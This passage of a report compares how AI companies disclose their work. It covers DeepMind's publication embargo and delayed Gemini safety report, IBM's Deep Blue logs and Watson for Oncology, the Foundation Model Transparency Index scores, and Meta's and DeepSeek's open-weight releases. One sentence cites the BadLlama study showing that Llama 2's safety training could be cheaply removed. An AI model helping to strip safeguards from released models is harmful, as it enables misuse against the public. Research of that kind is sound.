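The yearly count of papers may well be accurate, but an embargo hardly affects it. Suppose a laboratory finishes 300 papers a year at a steady rate, 20 of them on the methods behind its main model, and then imposes a six-month embargo on those 20. In the first year, ten of them are delayed into the next, so the laboratory publishes 290. In the second year, it publishes the ten late papers and ten of the new ones, so the total returns to 300 and stays there, even though every paper on the main model's methods now comes out six months late.

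Outright blocking would also be hard to detect. If the laboratory never released the 20 papers, its count would fall by 7%, and 20 extra papers on weather forecasting or protein structure would offset the drop. Researchers who want to publish have good reason to move to such subjects when the rules restrict only commercially sensitive work.

Citations are a somewhat better measure because they give more weight to papers that others found useful. DeepMind produced 12% of the world's most-cited AI papers of 2022, according to an analysis by the AI search startup Zeta Alpha, cited by Sifted. Only Google and Meta had more research impact. A large fall from that level would be meaningful, but citations take years to build up, and readers can't learn how Gemini works from a heavily cited biology paper.

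A more informative measure is how much of a company's best model an expert could rebuild from what the company has published. An expert could have rebuilt almost all of the Transformer in 2017, but could rebuild very little of Gemini. Albergotti (2024), in *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That’s a problem for innovation*, wrote that Google had shared little about how Gemini works. He quoted Daniel Zhang of Stanford University, who helped to set up the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Zhang said that large technology companies still published many AI papers, but that these were less likely to reveal how the most advanced models work. On this evidence, DeepMind's reply and its scientists' complaints can both be true.

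Google still publishes some facts about how it trains Gemini. It trained Gemini 2.5 on several groups of 8,960 chips, spread over multiple data centers, and 93% of the running time went into useful progress. Competitors learn from this that training across several sites works well, but not how large the model is, what data went into it or how Google trained it to reason.

Google is far more open about its chips. The 2026 review by Jouppi and colleagues covers five generations, up to the Ironwood chip of 2025, and explains which design choices lasted and why. Publishing hardware designs probably harms Google's competitive position less, because an AI chip takes two to three years to design, manufacture and deploy. By the time a competitor had copied Ironwood from the paper, Google would already be using something newer. But a rival can use a good training idea in its next model within months.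 Counting hardware and training papers equally will therefore make Google look more open than it is about the work that matters most to its rivals.

### The late safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

In late March 2025, about a week before the Financial Times story, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a system card. Fortune reported that the omission apparently violated promises the company had made. Google published the card about three weeks after the release, and an expert on AI governance called it "meager" and "worrisome".

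Fortune published *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust over delayed Gemini* (2025) at the end of August, four months after the document appeared. The lawmakers thought that Google had broken a promise it made with other developers at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The developers had promised to be publicly transparent about how they assess and manage severe risks, except where this would increase the risks or reveal sensitive commercial information. Google could argue that it complied, because it had called the March version experimental and the Seoul text set no deadline for reporting on individual models. That defence is weak if the public can already use the model, because people who use an experimental model run the same risks as people who use a finished one and need the test results at the same time.

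Haste is a more likely cause of this delay than commercial secrecy, since a safety report need not reveal how the company trained the model. Google was under heavy pressure to catch up with OpenAI, and it may have preferred to spend staff time on the launch rather than on writing up safety tests.

Google did better with its next major model, Gemini 3. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), the company published a report at launch explaining how it had tested the model against its thresholds for severe risk and why it judged the model safe to release. It had also given early access to the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and obtained assessments from independent evaluators such as Apollo Research. This is Google's own account, but outsiders can easily check when the report appeared. Google therefore disclosed risks more promptly in the same year that it reportedly became slower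 and more selective about publishing its methods.

### Departures in 2026

Several of the people behind Google's reputation for openness have since left or lost their old roles. John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis for AlphaFold, announced in June 2026 that he was leaving for Anthropic (Fortune, 2026). In July, PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team* cited a Financial Times analysis that found Google had reassigned most of the original AlphaFold authors within the past year. Google may therefore produce fewer papers like AlphaFold's, even if its reviewers would approve them.

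News came in August that Dean was also leaving, along with several other prominent researchers. Fortune (2026) reported that DeepMind staff were unsure whether Hassabis would keep any real influence in a new role as chairman, and whether power was moving from London to Google's headquarters in California.

Google's publication rules from 2023 and 2025 are better evidence of what it would do with a major advance today than the AlphaGo and Transformer papers, though the rules are known only from press reports. The papers are about ten years old, and the managers who let researchers publish them have less and less control. Google adopted the rules after seeing how much a published idea could be worth to a competitor.

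## Demonstrating a result without opening the system: IBM's Deep Blue and Watson

In a *public demonstration*, a company discloses a capability by letting outsiders watch a system perform a task. The audience learns that the system can succeed, but not how it works or how often it would fail in repeated tests. To find that out, outsiders need results from many trials, records of what the system computed, or a chance to test it themselves.

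IBM has staged two of the best-known demonstrations in AI. Its Deep Blue computer beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and its question-answering system Watson won a televised quiz in 2011.

### What the chess match showed

IBM hired the computer scientists Feng-hsiung Hsu and Murray Campbell in 1989 to build a chess computer, according to *Deep Blue*, the company's own account of the project. Their machine lost a six-game match to Kasparov in February 1996. It won the rematch, held in New York from 3 to 11 May 1997, with two wins, one loss and three draws.

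Anyone could follow the games move by move on IBM's website, but IBM had prepared the machine in secret. Schaeffer and Plaat's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* reported that, before the match, outsiders knew only that IBM had remade the chess chip for the new version and hired the grandmaster Joel Benjamin to improve the program's chess knowledge. According to Fine's *Deep Blue wins in final game of match*, IBM could also adjust the program between games, so Kasparov may have faced a slightly different opponent each day.

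Six games are also too few to show which player is stronger. If a computer and the champion each won a quarter of their games and drew the other half, the computer would win a six-game match about 39% of the time. A slightly weaker computer that won 20% of its games, lost 30% and drew half would still win about 26% of such matches. The computer-chess researchers Schaeffer and Plaat thought that Kasparov had played the better chess but failed to convert his chances. They also pointed out that IBM had paid for the match, so its computer had not needed to qualify by beating other grandmasters.

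Spectators can also misread what they see. Late in the first game, Deep Blue made an apparently pointless move, which Kasparov took for a sign of superior intelligence. Campbell told the writer Nate Silver, for a book published 15 years after the match, that because of a bug the program had failed to select a move and picked one at random.

### The dispute over the logs

Kasparov became suspicious during the second game, on 4 May. Deep Blue passed up a chance to win pawns and played a quiet bishop move that he thought only the best human players could find. He later resigned in a position he could have drawn. He could not understand how a machine capable of the bishop move had missed the draw, and he suggested that people might be choosing its moves. He wanted to see the printouts of the program's calculations.

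Fine reported that IBM's programmers agreed to seal each day's printouts but did not promise to give them to Kasparov. After the last game, the team's leader, C.J. Tan, said the logs would soon appear in journals (Weber, 1997, *IBM Chess Machine Beats Humanity's Champ*). The team denied any wrongdoing. About two weeks later, Kasparov complained in a Time magazine essay, *IBM Owes Mankind a Rematch*, that he still had not received the complete printouts. IBM eventually published the logs on the internet.

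During the match, IBM had a fair reason to withhold the logs, since they would have shown Kasparov how the program judged positions, and chess players don't give their opponents such notes between games. But IBM was not only Kasparov's opponent but also the match's organiser and sponsor, so it needed a way to answer doubts about fairness. Kasparov had asked for an independent arbiter to examine the log. A neutral expert bound to confidentiality could have done so without helping him prepare for the next game, much as outside evaluators now read AI companies' internal material under confidentiality terms.

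Schaeffer and Plaat considered the accusation of cheating unsubstantiated and attributed the bishop move to deeper search. The program had first favoured a queen move that won material. As it searched further ahead, its score for the queen move fell, because Kasparov would get too much in return. It spent about 15 minutes on the decision, instead of the usual three, and switched to the bishop move. The sequence of moves that would have given Kasparov a draw, which he missed, was slightly too long for the program to find.

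The team's later technical paper describes the rule that allowed such long searches. If the score of the best move had dropped by 15 points or more since the previous round of searching, Deep Blue could exceed its normal time, up to about a third of what remained on its clock. The paper also mentions a feature that was critical in the second game. The program gave a rook about half the usual credit for an open line when the pawn blocking that line might soon leave it by capturing an enemy pawn. Experts could have judged the accusation much better if they had had this information in May 1997.

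Some academics objected to the secrecy at the time. Daniel Sleator, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, where the project began, told Fine that the secrecy was "highly unusual" for something classed as research.

### The refused rematch

In his essay, Kasparov challenged IBM to a ten-game match over 20 days that autumn, with an independent organiser. He also wanted the logs of ten Deep Blue games against a neutral player or another computer, produced in front of his representative. These conditions would have helped him prepare, but also given the public much better evidence of how well the machine played.

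On the day of its victory, IBM said it would consider a third match. About a week later its team would not commit to one, and the IBM scientist Joe Hoane said there were "a lot of great chess players", according to Deseret News' *IBM team won't commit to Kasparov rematch*. *Blue funk* (Keene, 1997) reported that by early October IBM had turned Kasparov down and moved the machine to analysing data on finance, investment and medicine. An IBM spokesperson compared the win to climbing Mount Everest and said it was time to move on. Kasparov replied that IBM was behaving like an investor who takes the profits and runs.

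IBM had strong commercial reasons to stop. It estimated that the match had brought it $500 million of free publicity, according to Schaeffer and Plaat. Keene cites experts who put the figure at $200 million, for a prize fund of $1.1 million. By either rough estimate, IBM had much more to lose from a defeat than to gain from a second victory. Deep Blue was also an advertisement for the RS/6000 SP, the commercial computer it was built around. In September 1997 IBM announced a 58% speed increase for this model, according to the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on September 2nd*.

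IBM's stated reason may also be true. The team had spent years trying to beat the champion, and a research laboratory can reasonably move its staff to other work once they succeed. Nobody could measure how reliably the full 1997 machine beat strong players, because it never played another match. A small version with 24 chess chips instead of 480 had played two practice matches against grandmasters that year and won both by 1½–½. The full machine kept running for several years after its match, contrary to press reports that IBM had dismantled it.

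### The technical papers

IBM was much more open about Deep Blue's design. *Deep Blue System Overview* (Hsu, Campbell and Hoane, 1995), a conference paper, described the planned combination of custom chips and parallel search before the machine had played Kasparov. *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999) explained the revised chip about two years after the rematch. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) gave the full account, which the journal *Artificial Intelligence* published in early 2002.

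The full paper explains how the machine divided the work. One ordinary processor searched the first few moves and passed the resulting positions to the other 29, which searched a little further and passed the positions they reached to the chess chips. The chips searched the last few moves and scored each final position. They recognised about 8,000 features of a position, such as a trapped piece or a badly protected king, and most of the features and their weights were set by hand.

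The paper also corrects some of what the public had heard in 1997:

| | Known before the match | The 2001 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary processors | 32 | 30 |
| Chess chips | 512 | 480 |
| Positions searched per second | About 200 million | 126 million on average in long searches |
| Grandmasters who helped | Benjamin | Benjamin, De Firmian, Fedorowicz and Illescas |

The public speed figure overstated the machine's average by more than half, but it had some basis. The machine typically came close to 200 million positions per second in quiet positions and peaked at 330 million. The list of grandmasters is more awkward for IBM. Fine reported that on the day of the last game, the New York Times said IBM had hired additional grandmasters and had denied that they were helping. The Deep Blue paper confirms that three other grandmasters helped Benjamin prepare the opening moves, but it doesn't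 date their work.

Campbell and colleagues also acknowledged that the tuning of the machine's position scores was far from complete, that its processors could have shared the work more efficiently, and that newer methods for skipping unpromising moves might have improved it significantly. This information would have been useful to Kasparov in 1997, but by 2001 it could do little harm to IBM, which had retired the machine from chess four years earlier.

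The full account took more than four years to appear, whereas DeepMind published AlphaGo's algorithm on the day it announced the win over Fan Hui. IBM may not have caused much of the delay. The paper was long and had to pass expert review, and by August 2001 Hoane and Hsu worked for other companies. Their moves also make the paper weaker evidence of IBM's openness, because scientists who want credit will often publish their work once their employer has no reason to object.

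### Watson on television and in hospitals

Watson competed on *Jeopardy!*, an American quiz show whose clues often involve wordplay. Before the contest, IBM's researchers described its design in *Building Watson*, a 2010 article in *AI Magazine*. The program analysed the clue, searched its stored documents for possible answers, and ran many separate programs to score the evidence for each one. It then combined the scores into a confidence level and answered only if that level was high enough. The article also charted the accuracy of successive versions against that of past human winners.

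In February 2011 Watson beat the two most successful Jeopardy! contestants, finishing with $77,147 against $24,000 and $21,600. The broadcast displayed Watson's three leading answers and its confidence in each, so viewers could see when its confidence was low, as when it answered "Toronto" to a clue about American cities. Kasparov had wanted this kind of information about Deep Blue.

In 2012 IBM's research journal devoted a special issue to Watson. The researchers also reported that Watson had won 71% of 55 practice games against strong former contestants, a far better measure of reliability than one televised win. IBM did not release the complete program, so outsiders could not test it on their own questions. Still, IBM disclosed much more about Watson before the contest than it had about the improved Deep Blue.

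IBM then used the Watson name for other commercial products, including medical ones. Watson for Oncology, which doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York helped to train, recommended treatments for cancer patients. The quiz victory was poor evidence that it would recommend the right ones. A wrong quiz answer costs a contestant some money, and the host knows the right answer immediately. In cancer care, doctors may disagree about the best treatment, and they may not learn for years whether they chose well.

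In September 2017 the medical news site STAT reported that IBM was selling the product around the world without having published evidence that it improved patients' health. One published study, by an Indian hospital and IBM staff, found that the system's recommendations agreed with those of the hospital's cancer specialists in 93% of 638 breast cancer cases. But that rate doesn't show whether patients did better, or whether the 45 or so disagreements were harmless or dangerous.

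STAT then obtained slides that an IBM health executive had presented inside the company in mid-2017. STAT reported in July 2018 that the slides described "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations" and attributed them to training on a small number of invented patients instead of real cases. In one example, a lung cancer patient was already bleeding severely, and the system suggested a drug that can cause serious bleeding. Memorial Sloan Kettering said it believed this recommendation came from a test, not from the care of a real patient. IBM responded that it had used client feedback to improve the product and had released 11 software updates in the previous year.

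STAT reported that customers had spotted some of these errors themselves, but a hospital deciding whether to buy the system could not read the slides, and IBM was still promoting it. This omission was more serious than the missing chess logs because a doctor who trusted bad advice could harm a patient. IBM's many papers on how Watson worked could not make up for failing to disclose that risk.

### Publishing inventions so that nobody else can patent them

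IBM received more American patents than any other company every year from 1993 to 2021. It also gave away many inventions it chose not to patent. From 1958 to 1998 it described them in the *IBM Technical Disclosure Bulletin*, usually in a short article with a drawing or two.

Lawyers call this *defensive publication*. If an IBM engineer found a slightly better way to cool a disk drive, a dated description in the Bulletin should keep a rival from later patenting the same idea and demanding payment from IBM. Publishing costs much less than patenting, but IBM loses its own chance to patent the idea, immediately in most of Europe and after a year in the United States.

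A defensive publication does disclose the method, since it blocks a later patent only if a skilled reader could carry out the invention from it. But it tends to cover a company's less valuable ideas. IBM would want to patent an invention that it could license or use to keep rivals out, and around 2000 it was earning more than a billion dollars a year from its patents and other intellectual property. It might keep a manufacturing trick secret if competitors couldn't detect it in the finished product. The Bulletin suited ideas that IBM wanted to use freely but didn't need to patent or keep secret.

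IBM described both Deep Blue and Watson in outline before their victories. But when its reputation or sales were at stake, it held back records of how a particular system had behaved. It withheld Deep Blue's logs during the chess match, and a list of Watson's bad cancer recommendations while hospitals were buying the system. IBM has since documented its Granite language models well enough to score 95 out of 100 on the Foundation Model Transparency Index. In 1997 and 2017, however, its technical papers would have been a poor guide to whether it would promptly release evidence that might embarrass it.

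## Scoring companies on transparency

IBM's score of 95 comes from the Foundation Model Transparency Index. A *foundation model* is a large AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, that people can use for many tasks. Researchers at Stanford and several other universities published editions of the index in October 2023, May 2024 and December 2025. If the index measures the right things, a company's score would be a convenient summary of how open it has been.

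### How the researchers arrive at a score

Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, describe the latest procedure:

1. The team writes 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators. In 2025, 34 covered what goes into a model (data, computing power, methods, cost), 30 covered the model itself (size, abilities, risks, release) and 36 covered its use (customers, rules, incidents).
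2. The team invites companies to take part. Each one chooses its flagship model in consultation with the team.
3. The company has four weeks to write a report that answers all 100 questions. If an important company declines, the team searches its website, papers and regulatory filings instead. The team did this for six of the 13 companies in 2025, with help from an AI agent.
4. Two team members independently mark every answer 1 or 0. In 2025 they agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 marks and settled the other 138 by discussion.
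5. The company sees its marks and can dispute them or supply missing information. These replies raised the average score by 9.7 points in 2025.
6. The team adds up the marks and publishes the reports.

Every indicator is worth one point, so a company gets the same credit for publishing its terms of use, which all 13 did, as for revealing how much computing power it used to train its model, which only two did.

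### One indicator: computing power

Experts measure the computing power used to train a model by counting arithmetic operations. In 2024 the Israeli developer AI21 Labs reported 6.00 × 10²³ operations for its model Jurassic-2. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) states that Writer, an American company that sells AI to businesses, reported 8.2 × 10²³ operations over 74 days on 1,024 Nvidia chips. At the same pace, Jurassic-2 would have taken about 54 days. Outsiders can use such figures to estimate what a model cost and how it compares with others.

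AI21 Labs chose a newer model, Jamba 1.6, for the 2025 edition and gave no figure for operations, energy or carbon emissions. It said that its computing providers had sustainability programs and that it had used about 1,500 processors, but readers can't calculate the number of operations without knowing how long the processors ran. AI21 Labs had not withdrawn the number for its earlier model, but its mark for this indicator fell from 1 to 0 because it declined to give an equivalent number for the new one.

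Google explained its own refusal by saying that the number of operations, combined with facts about a model's design and data, could give competitors an idea of its approach and help attackers reverse-engineer the model.

### Scores from 2023 to 2025

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Who wrote the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 | Company |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 | Company |
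| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 | Company |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | Researchers |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | Company |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | Company |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | Company |
| DeepSeek | – | – | 32 | Researchers |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | Company |
| Alibaba | – | – | 26 | Researchers |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 | Researchers |
| Midjourney | – | – | 14 | Researchers |
| xAI | – | – | 14 | Researchers |
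| Average of all companies in that edition | 37 | 58 | 40.7 | |

Some of the 2023 and 2024 scores are calculated from the changes that the papers report. One passage of the 2025 paper gives Anthropic 43 and Meta 28, but scores of 46 and 31 fit the average of 40 given in its abstract. The 2023 and 2024 averages include companies that the table omits because the team did not score them in 2025. One was a group led by Hugging Face and ServiceNow, which had the top score of 85 in 2024.

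Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* ranked Meta first and Amazon last in 2023. Meta lost 29 points between 2024 and 2025, partly because it published no technical report for its Llama 4 model. Mistral, a French developer, lost 37 points and disclosed nothing about what went into its model.

The totals are much less informative than the scores by topic. This table shows the share of indicators that five companies met in 2025:

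| Topic (number of indicators) | IBM | Anthropic | OpenAI | DeepSeek | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power (9) | 100% | 0% | 0% | 44% | 22% |
| Basic facts about the model (4) | 100% | 25% | 0% | 75% | 75% |
| Risks (5) | 100% | 60% | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Safety measures in the model (5) | 80% | 80% | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Monitoring after release (7) | 100% | 57% | 71% | 0% | 29% |

OpenAI and the Chinese developer DeepSeek have similar totals, 35 and 32, but they received the same mark on only 53 of the 100 indicators. DeepSeek explained more about how it built its model, while OpenAI explained more about the risks.

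Companies are also more willing to publish good news. Twelve of the 13 published tests of their model's abilities, but only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested for risks before release and published the results when the model came out. Wan and colleagues suggest that ability scores help sell a model, while risk results could lead to lawsuits. Even the ability scores are hard to trust, because a model may do well on questions that were in its training data, and no company adequately disclosed how much the two overlapped.

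### How much of the fall in 2025 is real?

The average score fell by 17 points from 2024 to 2025, but the researchers didn't ask the same companies the same questions in both years, so the drop alone doesn't show that companies became less transparent.

The five companies or groups that left the index after 2024 had averaged about 63, while the four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5. The average for the nine companies in both editions fell only about 6 points, from 55.3 to 49.2. Changes in membership therefore account for nearly two thirds of the drop in the overall average. Seven of the nine still scored lower, but large gains by IBM and Writer offset much of their decline.

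The questions changed even more than the companies. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and the team adapted the other 36 from old ones. Some points became harder to earn. In 2024 a company could earn one with any clear description of several things its model could do, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for in the later stages of development. Others became easier. The team now asked for a company's five largest sources of data instead of all of them, and gave credit to a company that said it lacked a piece of information and named the supplier that had it. The totals don't show how the nine companies would have done on the old questions.

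Checking whether a company disclosed the same fact in both years is more reliable. AI21 Labs disclosed the size of its training data in 2024 but not in 2025. OpenAI named Microsoft as its computing provider in 2024 and named no provider in 2025. Meta gave the type and number of its chips in 2024 but only the type in 2025. The researchers picked these cases to illustrate a decline, so the cases don't show how common it was, but they show that some companies disclosed less for reasons unrelated to the scoring.

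### Companies score higher when they write their own reports

In 2025, companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54, while those whose reports the researchers wrote averaged 25. A company can tell the researchers things that no search would find, such as how it organises its staff. Searches also miss public information. On average, the AI agent found relevant material that the human team had overlooked on 13 indicators per company, and it missed material on eight.

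A company's score can depend heavily on how the researchers collect information. AI21 Labs scored 25 for Jurassic-2 in 2023, when the researchers searched for the information themselves, and 75 for the same model about six months later, when they first asked companies to write reports. OpenAI also submitted a report on the same model it had in 2023, but gained only one point. Bommasani and colleagues found that newly disclosed information added 14 points to the average company's score in 2024, which means much of that year's rise from 37 to 58 came from asking companies for it. Outside pressure can therefore increase disclosure, but the change in method makes the 2023 scores a poor baseline.

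Companies that decline to write a report may also be more secretive to begin with. Wan and colleagues tested this using six indicators that depend on something anyone can find, such as downloadable weights or a public log of changes. Companies that wrote their own reports met 4.6 of the six on average, and the others met 3.5. This gap is much smaller than the gap in total scores, which suggests both explanations are partly right.

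This makes Mistral's 37-point fall look less dramatic. In 2024 Mistral wrote its own report, about Mistral 7B, an open-weight model. In 2025 the researchers wrote the report, about Medium 3, whose weights Mistral keeps private. The questions also changed, so the fall reflects more than any change in Mistral's willingness to disclose. Anthropic's 46 is probably a little low because the researchers wrote its report too, although its staff did respond to their draft.

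The share of invited companies that agreed to write a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined, and none has a 2025 score. One company said its team was too busy to take part.

### What IBM discloses about Granite

IBM met six indicators that no other company met. For three of them, it listed the sources of the data it had licensed, released code that outsiders could use to train and run the model, and published a risk evaluation that outsiders could repeat. The scores by topic imply that the other three are among the four indicators on training data, which cover its languages, its subjects, whether a third party can get direct access to it, and whether outsiders could recreate it. Another company, Writer, met one of those four, and only IBM met the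 other three.

IBM also broke down its costs, which only one other company, Writer, did. IBM estimated that its Granite 3 8B model cost $10 million: $4 million to process data, $2 million to search for good training settings, $2 million for the final run of the main training stage, and $2 million for later training and experiments. An outsider who took the cost of the final run as the total would underestimate it by a factor of five.

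IBM took the exercise seriously, and almost all its answers follow the format of the researchers' examples. That probably helped its score, but a company can't score 95 through formatting alone. The Stanford center that houses the index has partnerships with IBM and Google, which the researchers say did not affect the results.

Granite cannot compete with the strongest models. Granite 3 8B has about 8 billion weights, which take up 16 gigabytes at two bytes each, so the model would fit on one of the 80-gigabyte chips that Writer used. Other companies lead in AI. In November 2026, PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had overtaken Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on a widely used index of ability. Size and cost are only rough guides to what a model can do, but a $10 million model was almost certainly far behind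 the leaders of its time.

IBM therefore gave away little that a leading developer would want to copy. Its score is strong evidence that a company can disclose nearly everything on the list without disaster, but it gives little reason to expect that IBM would publish how it built a model that was ahead of everyone else's.

The rest of the index fits this pattern fairly well. Writer, in second place, reported a cost of $7 million to $8 million. Wan and colleagues found that the models with the highest estimated computing power came from the developers that disclosed least about it. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, is an exception because it had little to lose but disclosed nothing about its data or computing power either.

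### Why business suppliers lead and the largest developers sit in the middle

The four companies that sell mainly to other businesses (IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon) averaged 68. The seven that serve both businesses and consumers averaged 30, and Meta and Midjourney, which serve mainly consumers, averaged 22.5.

Wan and colleagues argue that business customers have more use for the information. A bank that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of its risks and may want to know whether the developer trained it on pirated books, which probably doesn't matter to someone asking a chatbot for a recipe. Several developers gave some direct support for this in 2024, when they told the researchers that they had taken part because customers wanted to know about their transparency.

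All four business suppliers wrote their own reports, which might have inflated their lead. But the three other companies that did so (Google, OpenAI and Meta) averaged only 36, so most of the gap remains.

The explanation still has problems. Amazon sells to businesses but scored 39, less than Google or Anthropic. A supplier can also answer its customers' questions in private, and one company refused to take part because it thought such public transparency was inappropriate for a business supplier. The grouping is also crude, because Wan and colleagues put a company in the mixed group if it offers both a consumer phone app and its own programming interface, however much of its income comes from businesses. The leading group has only four companies, and three of them are small in AI or build inexpensive models, so customer demand is hard to separate from having less to protect, though both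 probably contribute.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and scored between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but gain little from a high one. The researchers also considered whether the Forum coordinates its members' disclosures, but knew of no evidence that it does.

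The large developers do slightly better than other companies on how people use their models, where they have the staff to write detailed policies, and considerably worse on data and computing power. The wish to avoid embarrassment can explain why a company would publish the easy things, but not this pattern in what the large developers leave out. Anthropic met at most three of the 34 indicators on what goes into a model. For 27 indicators across the whole index, it gave the same answer, that the information was proprietary and that secrecy protected its competitive advantages. A company that discloses freely where doing so does it little harm, and hardly at all where it would help a rival, would probably get a middling total. Embarrassment also fails to explain the result for xAI, which was a leading developer when the team scored it and was apparently willing to come joint last.

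### What the index leaves out

The researchers score models that companies have released. No indicator covers whether a company is using a stronger model internally, so a company could score 100 while keeping secret a model years ahead of its flagship. The closest indicators cover a roadmap of future products, the stages of a release, and how a company divides its computing power among its teams.

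Withholding methods barely lowers the score either. Five indicators most directly cover how a developer designed and trained its model: its basic properties, its detailed architecture, the stages of training, the aim of each stage, and the code. A company could fail all five and still match IBM's score of 95. The index also gives no credit for information that a company shares only with regulators or customers, such as a detailed file for the EU's AI Office.

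A company earns the same transparency point for publishing a promise whether or not it keeps it. WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported in July on the latest AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute. No company got more than a C+, and the reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened earlier commitments. A company can do that without losing transparency points. For example, one transparency indicator gives credit for disclosing the level of risk at which a company would refuse to release a model, so a company that raises the level and publishes the new one keeps its point.

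Stanford's 2026 AI Index, a broad survey of the field, also describes a decline in openness, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026). Its transparency scores come from the index discussed here, so they aren't independent confirmation. Its separate data on releases also suggest a decline. Among the notable models it tracked in 2025, the most common form of release was access through a programming interface, and few developers shared their training code.

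The Brazilian news report *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (Exame, October 2026) still treated the 2025 edition as current. Wan and colleagues expect later scores to rise because European law now requires developers to publish a summary of their training data.

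## Releasing model weights: Meta

Meta's transparency score fell from 60 in 2024 to 31 in 2025, although both scores were for models whose weights anyone could download. A company can release a model's weights and still explain little about how it made the model or what could go wrong with it.

### What a downloader gets

An open-weight release includes the weights and enough about the model's structure for other people to run it. In October 2026, Meta released Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion weights. Arab 48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026) explains that many of its layers contain 256 small networks called experts, and that the model uses eight of them for each piece of text. Only 42 billion weights, about 5% of the total, are active at a time, but the computer has to store all 816 billion. According to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance*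 (2026), Meta says two Apple Mac Studio computers with up to 1 terabyte of memory between them can do this. That is enough for one byte per weight, but not for the two bytes that developers often use, so the owner would have to run a compressed version.

Someone who has the weights can run the model in private, study its internal calculations, retrain it and pass on copies. Retraining can also remove the developer's safeguards. *BadLlama* (Gade, Lermen and colleagues, 2023) showed that the safety training of a version of Meta's Llama 2 could be undone for less than $200 without damaging the model's general abilities.

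A developer can release a model's weights and still keep the data, the training recipe and its failed attempts secret. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases included the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires, though Meta still calls its releases "open source."

A developer can't take back weights it has released. If a model runs only on the company's own servers, the company can fix a dangerous fault or switch the model off for everyone, but once people have downloaded the weights, it can't delete their copies. In February 2023, Meta sent the weights of its first Llama model only to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week someone had posted the weights on a public forum.

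### DeepSeek's detailed papers and low score

The Chinese developer DeepSeek publishes weights and unusually detailed papers. In its December 2024 report on its V3 model, it disclosed the model's size, the amount of training data and the cost of the final training run, which it estimated at $5.576 million for 2.788 million chip-hours. DeepSeek warned that this figure excluded earlier research and experiments. A month later it released R1, a model that reasons through problems step by step, with a paper on how it had trained the model to do so.

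In that method, the model writes a group of answers to one problem, and a program gives each answer a reward *r*, for instance 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. DeepSeek then calculates a score for each answer:

A = (r − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards in the group

Training makes answers with a positive A more likely and answers with a negative A less likely. If 4 of 16 answers are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so A is about +1.7 for each right answer and −0.6 for each wrong one. If only one answer is right, its A is about +3.9, so a rare success on a hard problem affects training more. DeepSeek also described two approaches that had not worked, including a tree search like AlphaGo's. This disclosure may have saved other laboratories from repeating them.

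DeepSeek did not release R1's training data or training code. Within days, engineers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, started a project called Open-R1 to rebuild the missing parts.

DeepSeek still scored only 32 out of 100 on the 2025 transparency index, partly because it disclosed little about risks and nothing about monitoring after release. Stanford's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) reports that the company also disclosed none of the key information about environmental impact. An engineer building a similar model would probably consider DeepSeek one of the most open companies in AI, but a regulator studying misuse of R1 would learn almost nothing from it. According to Stanford, companies that release weights tend to be more transparent than those that don't, but DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba are "quite opaque".

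### From LeCun's laboratory to Llama

Meta, then called Facebook, founded its AI research laboratory, FAIR, in 2013. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, was among the founders. He stepped down as director in 2018 but stayed on as chief AI scientist, according to AP (2025). LeCun has said he took the job on condition that the laboratory would publish its research. FAIR's scientists published papers and code, including PyTorch, free software that much of the field now uses to build neural networks.

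Meta released the first Llama model three months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, when Meta had nothing comparable to sell. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, writes that Llama gave Meta influence over other developers, while rivals earned more by selling access to their models.

Meta soon made its weights easier to get but disclosed less about its training data. The first Llama paper listed every source of training data and its share of the total. In July 2023 Meta allowed most companies to use Llama 2 commercially, though those with more than 700 million monthly users, in practice its largest competitors, had to ask for permission. Meta described Llama 2's training data only as a new mix from public sources. Writers sued Meta that month over books in the first model's training data, so a detailed list had become a legal risk.

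Even then, Meta did not release everything. In June 2023 it published a paper on Voicebox, a program that can imitate a person's voice, but kept the model and code private because of the risk of misuse.

### Zuckerberg's argument in 2024

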